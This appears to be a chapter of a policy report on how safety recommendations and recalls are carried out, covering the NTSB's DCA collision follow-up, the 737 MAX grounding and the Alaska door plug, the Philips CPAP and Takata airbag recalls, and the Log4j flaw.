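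That did not give the findings any more legal force. The board issued 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In May 2026 the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, who apparently counted them differently, told senators it was making progress on 19 of 35, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026). The Air Current reported that the FAA's formal response promised only to evaluate some of the proposals, with updates on all of them by 31 May 2027.

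In July 2026, NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy complained in a statement on the open recommendations that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the gaps (Homendy, 2026). By September the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, and the FAA had still not agreed to require ADS-B In.

The board then depended on Congress. The Senate had passed one bill in December 2025 and the House a weaker one in April 2026, by 396 votes to 10, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. Homendy objected that the House bill would ask the FAA to write rules for "the best locator technology" instead of requiring ADS-B In, and would exempt some business jets and small aircraft. In comments on a House draft, the NTSB proposed that Congress simply order the FAA to carry out the recommendation, citing it by number, as Congress did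 after the 737 MAX investigations.

On 7 December 2026, lawmakers announced a compromise that would require aircraft in crowded airspace, including military aircraft, to carry systems that help pilots locate other traffic, except on high-security missions, according to the Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC* (2026). The bill still needed a vote. The FAA closed a route in weeks because it could act alone and at little cost, but the requirement that owners buy equipment was still unfinished 22 months after the collision. Installing the equipment will probably take years more. A House draft from March gave owners until the end of 2031 to fit collision-avoidance equipment to existing aircraft, with a possible two-year extension.

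### Inquiries with weaker follow-up

The US Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to do for computer security what the NTSB does for transport. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022, under an executive order from the previous year, with members from government and technology companies. It had no subpoena power, no permanent investigators like the NTSB's and no authority over the companies it studied. It published three reviews, the first on the Log4j flaw.

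The US Cyber Safety Review Board's third review, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. Two months later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the review and was acting on the recommendations that applied to it. So an advisory body with no powers can prompt a response, at least when it names one company that controls the fix and sells a lot to the government. Neither condition holds for a flaw in free code that thousands of firms use.

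The board was easy to remove. In January 2025 the department ended the terms of everyone on its advisory committees, including the board's members, who were then investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. An administration would find it much harder to stop the NTSB from following up on its recommendations, because the NTSB is legally independent, has Senate-confirmed members and publishes a list of the recommendations that are still open.

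UK public inquiries held under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel witnesses and documents, but they cannot rule on civil or criminal liability. Each inquiry normally disbands after its final report, leaving nobody responsible for checking whether ministers have kept their promises.

The Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, shows what can happen when officials don't act on the findings of an earlier investigation. A fire at another London block, Lakanal House, had killed six people in 2009. In 2013, the coroner urged the government to clarify its guidance on the fire safety of buildings. The Grenfell inquiry's final report, in September 2024, criticised the responsible department for failing to do so. As in Washington, investigators of a second disaster had to explain why officials had not acted on the advice that followed the first.

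In the same month, the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee published *Public Inquiries*, its review of how inquiries work. The committee found that governments often accept recommendations and then fail to implement them, and it called for a new parliamentary committee to monitor progress. In February 2025 the government agreed to publish a record of the recommendations that inquiries have made since 2024 and what it has done about them. Parliament and bereaved families can use this record to check the government's progress, but it excludes older recommendations, including many that prompted the complaint.

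### Does publication change behaviour?

The best evidence that a public record can improve safety comes from US mining. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety violations in their financial reports. Federal regulators already published the same information online, so the law mainly changed who was likely to notice it.

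*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen and colleagues, 2017) isolated the effect by comparing mines whose owners had to file with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law. Citations for safety violations fell by about 11% in the first group relative to the second, and injuries by about 13%. Labour productivity fell by a little under 1%, which suggests that some of the safety improvements slowed work. Share prices and mutual fund holdings also responded, and the researchers concluded that greater awareness among investors was the likely reason.

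The comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without the law. This may not be true, because an explosion at a public company's mine in West Virginia killed 29 people three months before the law passed, and public companies may have faced extra scrutiny anyway. Mine operators also report their own injuries and could have underreported them. Citations fell by a similar amount, and they are harder to hide because federal inspectors write them.

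The result applies less directly to a regulator than to a listed company. The NTSB's database has long shown which of its recommendations the FAA has left open, but the FAA has no shareholders. The closest equivalent to shareholders is Congress, which controls the FAA's budget and can order it to act, though lawmakers paid attention only after the Washington collision.

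## Grounding the 737 MAX and the conditions for its return

Accident investigators can only recommend a repair, but a regulator can ban the use of a product until it is repaired. In aviation, such a ban is called a grounding. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the ban 20 months later. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) called it the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history.

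### From type certificate to grounding

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains that an airliner needs three approvals before it carries passengers. A type certificate approves the design, and a production certificate allows the manufacturer to build it. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. A type certificate normally lasts indefinitely, and the FAA rarely suspends or revokes one.

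When a fault appears in service, the FAA usually issues an airworthiness directive, which requires operators to inspect, repair or replace something. The manufacturer develops a correction, the FAA approves it, and operators install it, normally by a deadline and while the aircraft keep flying. If the danger is urgent, the FAA can issue an emergency directive or ban flights. Other countries make their own decisions about aircraft registered there.

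The FAA used both of these emergency powers on the MAX. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, it issued an emergency directive that required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved when it should not. The directive, which the FAA called an interim measure, left MCAS unchanged. The FAA told Boeing to address the software, but until that happened the safety of each flight depended on how quickly the pilots reacted, and the procedure did not prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

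After that crash, the FAA received satellite tracking data on 11 March and analysed it until the early hours of 13 March. Wreckage showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could operate. Together with data from the Lion Air flight recorder, this evidence pointed to a possible common cause, and the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March. FAA staff had warned three months earlier of more fatal crashes.

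Under the directive, airlines kept flying and Boeing kept delivering aircraft, while crews and passengers bore the risk of a delayed fix. The grounding left airlines with idle aircraft and Boeing with jets it could not deliver, which gave Boeing, the company that controlled the design, a strong reason to correct it.

### What had to change before flights resumed

In August 2020, the FAA (2020) published a preliminary review of the MAX that listed seven safety issues and Boeing's proposed corrections.

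| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor | The software compares both sensors, and MCAS does not use a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate again and again | It activates once per event, and again only after the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Repeated commands could move the stabiliser too far | A limit leaves pilots enough control to fly the aircraft with the control column alone |
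| Crews could not manage the stabiliser and the warnings together | Boeing wrote or revised eight procedures and proposed new training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors needed an optional display | The alert works on every MAX |
| A rare computer fault could move the stabiliser and demand a quick response | The two flight control computers check each other and shut down false commands |
| A repair firm miscalibrated a sensor and nobody noticed | Repairers make an extra independent check, and operators test both sensors on each aircraft before its return |

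The computer fault played no part in either crash. Boeing at first concentrated on when MCAS activated and reset. Boeing and the FAA found the fault later, when they reviewed the whole system that moves the stabiliser, and Boeing also found wiring that broke the FAA's separation rules. This wider review was close to the assessment that the Joint Authorities Technical Review had found missing from the original certification. Several parties worked on the corrections, although nobody had first settled how much each was to blame. Boeing rewrote the software, Collins revised its repair manual, and airlines had to test sensors and train pilots.

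This time the FAA did not delegate any decisions on whether the MCAS changes met its rules. By August 2020 more than 40 of its staff had spent over 60,000 hours on the work. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), crews from Southwest, American, United and Aeromexico took part in workload tests in December 2019. Using airline pilots mattered because Boeing had originally assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, based on guidance for test flights. The FAA concluded that no failure of the revised system required exceptional skill or an immediate reaction.

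A board of experts who had not been involved in the original certification reviewed the changes, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the training, which now included simulator sessions. Steve Dickson, then the FAA administrator, took the training and flew the aircraft for two hours.

### Releasing the aircraft one at a time

The FAA approved the design on 17 November 2020, just over two years after the Lion Air crash. The next day it lifted the ban and issued a directive requiring the corrections. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) lists the work on each aircraft: new software for the flight computers and cockpit displays, changes to the wiring and flight manual, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors, and a readiness flight. Airlines also had to follow stricter rules about which broken equipment they could fly with,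 and the FAA had to approve each US airline's pilot training.

The directive covered 72 aircraft on the US register, out of 390 worldwide. Boeing had also built 450 that it had been unable to deliver, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). For these, FAA inspectors instead reviewed each aircraft in person and issued the airworthiness certificate themselves, a job they had previously left to Boeing's staff.

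The FAA's directive was about as strong as an order to repair products already in use can be, because no US airline could legally fly a MAX that lacked the correction. In an ordinary recall, the product stays in use while the maker tries to reach its owners. The FAA could not impose the same conditions on the 318 aircraft registered abroad, so it recommended that other regulators adopt the directive and treat its training requirements as a minimum.

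It is harder to say how much of the repair the grounding caused. Boeing was already working on the software when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, so it would probably have made some correction to MCAS anyway. The grounding more clearly explains why every aircraft had the correction before flying again, and it gave the FAA time to examine issues other than MCAS.

### The 2020 Act and what the FAA did with it

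Congress changed the approval process with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The act repealed instructions Congress had given the FAA two years earlier to speed up certification, in part by making full use of delegation.

Several of its provisions match particular failures in the MAX's approval. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a summary last updated in March 2025, describes how the agency carried them out.

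| What went wrong with the MAX | Duty under the Act | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| FAA officials learned late that Boeing had redesigned MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information | Required applicants to list all known new and changed systems in one document at the start |
| Boeing's unit reviewed the MCAS safety documents | The FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions about pilots | Began delegating less and examining assumed reaction times more closely |
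| Delegated staff felt undue pressure | Companies may not interfere with them | Required companies to investigate and report interference, and let staff speak to the FAA at any time |
| Nobody assessed MCAS as a complete function | Updated designs must undergo an integrated safety analysis | Proposed a rule for consistent assessments across aircraft systems |

The Act also extended whistleblower protection to employees of manufacturers and their suppliers. In October 2021, the FAA told its staff to review each new person that companies with delegated design work chose to act on the FAA's behalf.

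These steps came slowly, and the summary is the FAA's own account. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by its Democratic staff, drew on accounts from seven named engineers and managers from the FAA, Boeing and GE. It found that the FAA had missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing its workforce and had not yet run the annual safety survey the Act required. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general had found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 25 engineers and technical project managers for about 1,500 delegated staff. That ratio was little better than during the MAX's certification.

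The whistleblowers also said the conflict of interest in delegation extended beyond Boeing. Richard Kucera, a former GE engineer, said he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass. A law against interference does not remove that conflict if the company still decides both what work its employees must finish and what they must evaluate for the FAA.

In January 2023, the FAA appointed 24 experts to review Boeing's safety culture, as the Act required. In 2024, after another MAX had failed in flight, they reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety. They made 53 recommendations: 44 to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted all of them.

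### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9, one of the MAX models, was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug came off the fuselage. The plug was a door-sized panel that filled an exit the airline did not use. Seats beside the hole lost headrests and a tray table. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, but the accident could easily have been much worse.

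The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upwards were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. In September 2023, workers at its factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets. None of the door team on duty had opened one before, and nobody created the record that Boeing's procedures required. The next day someone closed the plug without its bolts. Quality inspectors did not check it because, without the record, they had no sign that anyone had opened it.

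The MCAS corrections had nothing to do with this fault, but investigators again found problems with supervision. Boeing's instructions for removing parts had caused documented compliance problems for at least ten years. The FAA had accepted corrections from Boeing that did not work, and its records did not let its inspectors see that the same problem kept coming back. The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor.

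The 2020 Act could in principle have helped here. It gave the FAA 30 days to start writing a rule that would require manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks. By December 2021 the FAA had not published a proposal. The requirement was not yet in force when Boeing built the Alaska aircraft, and the company's own system was voluntary, immature and without formal FAA oversight. Even with an earlier rule, Boeing might not have caught the four missing bolts.

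The FAA's control over airworthiness certificates did not prevent the Alaska accident either. Boeing lost the power to issue them for the MAX in 2019, so the FAA itself must have certified the Alaska aircraft. A check at the end of production is a poor way to find bolts missing behind a cabin wall, especially when the paperwork shows no work there. NTSB member J. Todd Inman complained that the FAA had not provided enough inspectors to cover every shift on Boeing's factory floor.

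The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the day after the accident and let them return after inspections. It also capped MAX production at 38 a month. Output fell well below the cap in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported, so the cap probably did little to reduce production. But it meant that Boeing needed the FAA's approval to build more than 38 a month. The agency raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 after inspecting the production lines. In May 2026 it approved an increase to 47, according to AviationPros.

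The board sent 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing, which had already taken at least 20 corrective steps by the time the report appeared. Those steps included a new plug design that makes an incomplete closure less likely. The NTSB asked the FAA to require the design on existing aircraft after certifying it.

### Giving authority back to Boeing

By 2022, the FAA had also taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for Boeing's larger 787, because of production faults. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency. This was a sensible way to test whether Boeing's staff would apply the same standard as government inspectors. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates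 for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

The comparison has limits because the FAA announced the result without publishing the figures behind it, and Boeing's staff knew that their authority depended on how the trial went. The change may still improve oversight if inspectors spend the time they save on the assembly line, where the door-plug error happened. The FAA also kept other controls. In November 2026 Boeing was opening another 737 production line, and *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle as its 737 North Line comes to life* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the company still had to pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from it.

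On 3 August 2026 the FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7, the smallest version, after nearly a decade of review. Before approving it, the agency required changes to the flight-control software, the cockpit alerts and the engine anti-ice system, based on the Act and NTSB recommendations. The old anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. By 4 December Boeing was days from delivering the first MAX 7 to Southwest. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) expected it to enter airline service the following spring.

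### What the delay cost

The Senate Commerce Committee's staff put the cost of the crashes and the grounding to Boeing at more than $20 billion. Boeing would have lost some of that money even without the grounding, because the crashes killed 346 people. It had been trying to avoid a much smaller expense, the discount it had promised Southwest if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. That discount was worth about $200 million on Southwest's firm orders.

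Nobody can say exactly how many lives the 20-month grounding saved. The MAX had two fatal crashes in less than two years of service, so another 20 months at that rate would have meant about two more. Pilots now knew about MCAS, which might have lowered the rate, while the growing fleet would have increased the number of flights. This crude estimate suggests that the grounding was worth a large commercial loss. It is weaker evidence that the FAA needed all 20 months, because the agency spent some of them on faults that had not caused either crash.

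A less dramatic drawback is that new aircraft still take longer to approve. Broderick reported in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* that new products were taking longer than ever to approve, partly because of the 2020 Act. The MAX 7's anti-ice system is a reason to think some of that time was not wasted.

But delay can also hold back a safety improvement. The Act set a deadline for new aircraft to meet a modern standard for cockpit alerts. In December 2022, Congress waived it for the MAX 7 and the largest version, the MAX 10, and in return required two safety improvements across the MAX fleet, as Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* explains. One adds a calculated source of angle-of-attack data, and the other lets pilots shut off stall and overspeed warnings, which can be false and distracting when a sensor fails.

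Congress counted the deadlines for the MAX's required safety enhancements from the approval of the MAX 10, which came only on 20 October 2026. One year after that date, the FAA must stop issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft without the enhancements, according to its *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). Airlines have three years from the approval to fit them to the aircraft they already fly, so a MAX without them can legally carry passengers until October 2029, almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

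## Recalling medical devices and vehicles through a chain of sellers and users

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX until airlines had corrected each aircraft. But most products have far more owners, and no official checks each unit before someone uses it again. The usual remedy is a recall, in which the maker removes or corrects a faulty product. A recalled breathing machine or car often stays in use while the notice passes from the maker to distributors, hospitals or dealers, and finally to the person who has it.

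### The steps of a US device recall

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices in the United States, from surgical masks to pacemakers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) describes how the FDA and device makers share the work of a recall. Some steps can overlap.

| Step | Maker | FDA | Distributors, hospitals and patients |
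|---|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Decides to recall, writes a plan, and reports to the FDA within 10 working days if there is a risk to health | Reviews the plan and recommends changes | Hospitals report deaths and serious injuries, which may prompt a recall |
| Notify | Contacts buyers and arranges removal or correction | May publish its own warning | Pass the notice on, and return the device or have it corrected |
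| Classify | Supplies information | Rates the hazard from class I (most serious) to class III | No role |
| Check | Checks that customers got the notice and acted on it, and sends progress reports | Reads the reports and contacts some customers itself, in "audit checks" | Answer questions |
| Complete | Declares that it has recovered or corrected all it reasonably can | Records the declaration | No role |
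| Terminate | Asks the FDA to close the recall | Closes it after deciding that the maker has made all reasonable efforts | No role |

The FDA can also order a recall, but it must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. It then orders the maker to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and clinicians to stop using it. After giving the maker a chance for a hearing, the agency can turn this into a recall order.

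The maker has much more freedom in an ordinary recall than under a recall order. It decides in its plan whom to notify and how, and the FDA can recommend changes but cannot require them. The maker's checks and progress reports, which an order would require, are also optional.

This freedom matters most when the maker chooses a weak correction. In 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about reports that a silicone breathing tube could block a patient's airway. Two days later the maker sent customers a safety notice with new advice on what to do if that happened, and the FDA classified the recall as class I. The maker did not tell customers to remove the tubes and stop using them until July 2024, after 77 complaints. The recall was still open a year later.

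### What the 2025 audit found

GAO examined 3,934 device recalls that began between October 2019 and September 2024. Makers started all of them voluntarily, including 145 after the FDA told the maker that its device broke the law and one after the agency formally requested the recall. In the other 96%, the maker had found the problem itself. In 1990 Congress gave the FDA the power to order device recalls, which the agency has used four times, most recently in 1992. Those orders covered a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

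The threat of a recall order may be enough to get a maker to act. FDA officials told GAO about a maker that wanted only to change a device's instructions, but agreed to remove the device after emails and several calls with the agency. The industry lawyers Newberger, Mullen and Walsh (2025) wrote in *Recalls* that makers usually reach an agreement with the FDA, which can publish its own warning if they do not. But officials also described ordering a recall as slow and costly, which weakens the threat. The FDA sometimes wanted makers to contact patients directly when the makers thought that telling doctors was enough, and it could only encourage them to do so.

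When GAO did its analysis, 62% of the recalls were still ongoing, including 880 that had begun before October 2022. The FDA had terminated 1,408, including 98 class I recalls that took an average of 632 business days, or about two and a half years, from start to termination. The other 252 class I recalls were still open, so the final average will probably be higher.

These figures are a poor measure of how many devices were repaired, because "terminated" is an administrative status. The FDA terminates a recall when it judges that the maker has made all reasonable efforts, and some of the devices may still be in use or missing. A recall can also stay open after the maker's work is done. The FDA closed class I recalls an average of 263 business days after the maker declared that it had finished. Trade associations complained that patients and doctors may avoid a device in the meantime because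 its recall looks unresolved.

GAO reported that the FDA missed its target of closing a recall within three months of completion in 74% of cases. This is a share of the 1,408 terminated recalls, or about 1,040. It cannot be a share of all 3,934 recalls, because makers had completed only about 1,500 of them. GAO's measure was lenient, since it counted three months as 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months. An earlier GAO audit found that 51% of closures were late for 2005 to 2009, so late closures have probably become more common. These are delays in the FDA's paperwork, though, and not necessarily in the repair.

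The progress reports come closer to measuring how many devices in use were fixed. They should state how many customers the maker notified, how many replied and how many devices were returned. FDA officials told GAO that they often do not review these reports or visit customers, because they have too few staff and prioritize the most serious recalls and the early steps of a recall. The agency tried to add three recall staff and a contractor, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the agency also lost the contractor.

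The early steps of a recall have become faster. The average time to classify a class I recall fell from 45 business days in 2020 to 32 in 2024. In November 2024, the FDA began publishing early alerts about some potentially serious recalls before classifying them. In one case, it warned the public three business days after the recall began.

GAO made two recommendations to the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA. The department agreed to plan how many recall staff the FDA needs, but said only that it would consider whether the FDA should seek the power to require changes to a maker's recall plan. GAO lists both recommendations as open. FDA officials warned that they might not be able to use new powers without more staff.

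### The Philips breathing machines

Senators asked for the audit after a recall that went badly. Philips Respironics, a US subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, made ventilators and machines for sleep apnoea, a condition in which the airway closes during sleep. The sleep apnoea machines, called CPAP and BiPAP, keep the airway open by blowing air through a mask. To stop a rattle that kept users awake, the company packed its machines with polyurethane foam like that found in sofas. The foam could break down, and users might then breathe in or swallow black particles and invisible chemicals.

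The first complaints reached Respironics in 2010, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Philips kept complaints about dangerous breathing machines secret while company profits soared* (2023), part of a joint investigation with the news organisation ProPublica. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The journalists found that the company had withheld more than 3,700 complaints over more than a decade, PBS reported in *Investigation finds Philips hid safety issues with its CPAP machines for years*. The FDA still received hundreds of complaints about the machines over many years but never ordered a recall, ProPublica found. The agency receives two to four million such reports a year about all devices.

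Philips says it acted as soon as it learned of the problem's "potential significance". Reuters' *Philips wins Dutch court battle with shareholders over recall* (2026) reported that an Amsterdam court partly supported the company in October 2026, when it refused shareholders an inquiry into the recall. The judges saw no indication that Philips had known of the problems long before it issued a warning, and no reason why its executives should have intervened earlier at Respironics. Both accounts could be right if the complaints stayed inside the subsidiary. But the judges were deciding whether to order an inquiry, so they ruled without the evidence one might have gathered.

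Philips told the FDA in April 2021 that it intended to act, and began the recall in June. The number of devices in use is uncertain, as the FDA (2024) puts the total at 15 million worldwide, while *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m* (Darroch, 2026) gives 5.5 million.

Many patients had got their machines from home medical equipment suppliers, and Philips did not have contact details for all of them. In March 2022, nine months into the recall, the FDA judged the company's efforts to notify people inadequate. It ordered Philips to ask suppliers and other buyers for patients' details and contact those patients within 30 days, or to obtain documents showing that the supplier had told them. ProPublica found that some patients did not learn of the recall for months or years and kept using the machines.

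A ban on use would also have been dangerous, because some patients faced significant risks if they stopped treatment without a substitute. The FDA listed CPAP and BiPAP machines as in shortage from September 2021 to July 2023. Doctors and patients worried that replacing machines in the order people had registered would ignore the risks to individual patients of going without treatment. The FDA passed these concerns on to Philips, whose website let patients submit information to support a request for priority.

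### Replacing the machines and counting them

In September 2021 Philips announced that it would repair or replace the recalled sleep machines within about 12 months, using silicone foam in the repairs. Respiratory Therapy (2022) reported that six months later people had registered about 2.6 million machines, but the company had shipped only 650,000 replacements in the United States. In April 2023 the FDA corrected a figure on the company's website, 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits". The figure included kits that Philips had sent only to its own repair centres, and considerably fewer machines had reached patients.

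Some repairs also introduced new faults. In some repaired ventilators, the replacement silicone foam could come off its backing and block the air inlet. Philips gave some repaired sleep machines incorrect or duplicate serial numbers, which could make them deliver the wrong prescription or no treatment. During an inspection in late 2021, the FDA learned that the new foam had failed a chemical emissions test in one similar device sold abroad. ProPublica reported that laboratories working for Philips later found that the foam gave off formaldehyde, a known carcinogen. Philips says the machines are safe.

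In May 2022 the FDA proposed to order Philips to repair, replace or refund machines made after November 2015. It got similar terms in April 2024 through a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The decree requires Philips to carry out a remediation plan agreed with the FDA, have an independent expert review its tests of the silicone foam, and let another expert inspect its other respiratory-care factories. Until Philips meets set conditions, it may not sell new CPAP and BiPAP machines in the United States, with limited exceptions. EMDT's *Philips Faces Consent Decree that Restricts Sales of New Sleep Apnea Devices* reports that the decree also names Roy Jakobs, the group's chief executive, personally.

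The decree probably did little to speed up the replacement of sleep machines. In explaining the terms, Philips reported that it had already dealt with more than 99% of the registered sleep machines it could act on. Its work on the ventilators was still unfinished, and the ban on new sales gave the company a strong reason to complete it. Patients could not speed this up, because Philips handled every ventilator through the home-care suppliers.

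By February 2026 Philips had dealt with 79,000 of 133,000 registered ventilators in the United States, according to Sleep Review (2026). In April Philips' *Remediation progress update* (2026) gave 83,000 of 133,000, or 62%. By 2 November Philips gave 102,000 of 102,000. It reached 100% partly because 31,000 ventilators had dropped out of the total since April, while it had dealt with only 19,000 more. Measured against April's total, the rate would be 77%.

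The explanation may be innocent, because Philips counts a ventilator only if it has the information it needs and the customer still has the device, and some owners may have discarded theirs. Its totals also leave out anyone who never registered, and it closed US and Canadian registration for the sleep machines at the end of 2024, according to Philips' *Sleep & Respiratory Care* (2021). A "remediated" patient does not necessarily have a new or repaired machine, because Philips includes people who took a payment instead. The company nevertheless finished the steps the US plan required, for sleep machines in July 2026 and for ventilators in October, more than five years after the recall began.

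Compensation was handled separately from the recall. In 2024 Philips agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle US injury claims, without admitting fault. In early 2025 it paid €1,025 million for those claims and for patients' medical monitoring, according to Philips (2025). The FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines, but these reports do not establish that the foam caused the deaths, and Philips maintains that the foam did no "appreciable harm".

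In November 2026 Philips announced an agreement in principle with the US Justice Department to settle criminal and civil investigations. Darroch reported that the company had already paid the €288 million. According to Lecourrier.vn's *Philips annonce un accord "de principe" concernant le rappel d'appareils de sommeil* (2026), it had only set the money aside and expected to pay in early 2027, once the documents were final. French prosecutors are still investigating possible aggravated fraud and failure to report safety risks. Philips had replaced most of the registered sleep machines by the time of the US injury settlement, so the injury payment cannot have caused the replacements, though the fear of lawsuits may have helped.

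### Takata's airbags

Carmakers can find the owners of their products more easily than Philips can, because US states register cars. The recalls of airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata show how much registration helps. Takata's inflators used ammonium nitrate, a propellant that can degrade after years of heat and humidity. A degraded inflator can burst in a crash and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Honda began the first recall in 2008, and for years afterwards carmakers recalled vehicles piecemeal as new failures emerged. The recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators in the United States, across 19 carmakers. By 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had confirmed 28 US deaths from the inflators.

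In November 2015 NHTSA took control of the repair schedule. Replacement inflators were scarce, so the agency ranked vehicles by risk, put older cars in hot, humid states near the front, and set deadlines for carmakers to obtain parts and finish repairs. An independent monitor, the lawyer John Buretta, oversaw progress and pressed carmakers to contact owners by phone, text and home visit as well as by letter. Philips had no similar ranking by risk when it began its recall.

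Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, but the recalls continued. US law makes a carmaker responsible for defects in the parts it installs, so each of the 19 carmakers had its own duty to repair its cars free of charge. Customers would be much worse off if only the failed supplier had to act. Spreading the duty across carmakers had a drawback, because they repaired cars at very different speeds.

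In late 2017 carmakers had replaced fewer than half of the inflators then under recall. By 2024 they had replaced more than four-fifths, but millions remained. Early on, they fitted some cars with new Takata inflators of a similar design, which they later had to replace. The remaining cars tend to be old and to have changed hands several times, so recall letters go to the wrong address. Carmakers have warned owners of some of the most dangerous models not to drive them, but federal law does not prohibit owners from driving unrepaired cars.

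### When the maker can send the fix itself

Some recalls need no visit to a dealer. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million US cars because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to make sure that drivers paid attention, and it sent the cars new software over the internet. After two of Waymo's driverless taxis hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix, the company updated its whole fleet by mid-January 2024, a month before it filed the recall of 444 vehicles. Waymo both designed and operated the taxis, so it needed nobody else's cooperation. Software in medical devices can sometimes be fixed remotely too. The maker of an insulin pump, for example, may be able to correct a fault in the software that calculates doses without taking the pump back.

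Who can apply the fix seems to explain much of the difference between these cases and the slower ones, though more at the end of a recall than at the beginning. In March 2022, Philips still had roughly two million registered machines to replace. Their users had come forward, but the company could not supply enough machines. Takata's recalls also began with a shortage of parts. Later, the slow recalls depended on people whom the maker could not find or who did not respond, a stage that software updates largely avoid. The kind of fault also matters, since no update can replace foam or a propellant.

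Repair also depends on whether owners may keep using the unrepaired product. An airline that skipped the MAX corrections could not fly the aircraft, but a driver who ignores an airbag recall can still drive the car.

A maker that can reach every copy of its product can also distribute an inadequate correction quickly. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update was good enough, after crashes involving cars that had received it. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

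## Log4j: when every user must install the fix

Tesla could correct two million cars remotely because it had a connection to each one. The volunteers who maintain Log4j, free software included in thousands of other programs, had no connection to the copies in use. When a dangerous flaw in Log4j became public in December 2021, they could publish a corrected version, but every organisation with an old copy had to find and replace it.

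### A logging tool inside thousands of products

Most large programs keep a log, a record of errors, logins and other events that staff consult when something goes wrong. Log4j writes these records for programs written in Java. It dates from 1999 and is open source, so anyone may read the code, copy it and build it into a product. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software projects.

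In July 2013 a contributor proposed a feature that let Log4j fetch data from other computers while writing a log entry, and the project's team accepted it. The feature did not properly check these requests. Programs routinely log text that outsiders send them, so an attacker could send text that made the machine run the attacker's code. US government analysts rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

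Developers had little reason to write their own logging tool when a good one was free. They downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on it. A developer might use Log4j unknowingly, by choosing a component that relied on another component that used it, and the buyer of the finished product knew even less about what the product contained.

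| Party | What it could do | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Log4j's maintainers | Correct the component | A list of who used it |
| Makers of products containing Log4j | Put the corrected version into their products | In many cases, knowledge of what their other components contained |
| Organisations running those products | Install the update or switch the product off | Knowledge of where Log4j was, and an update until the maker supplied one |

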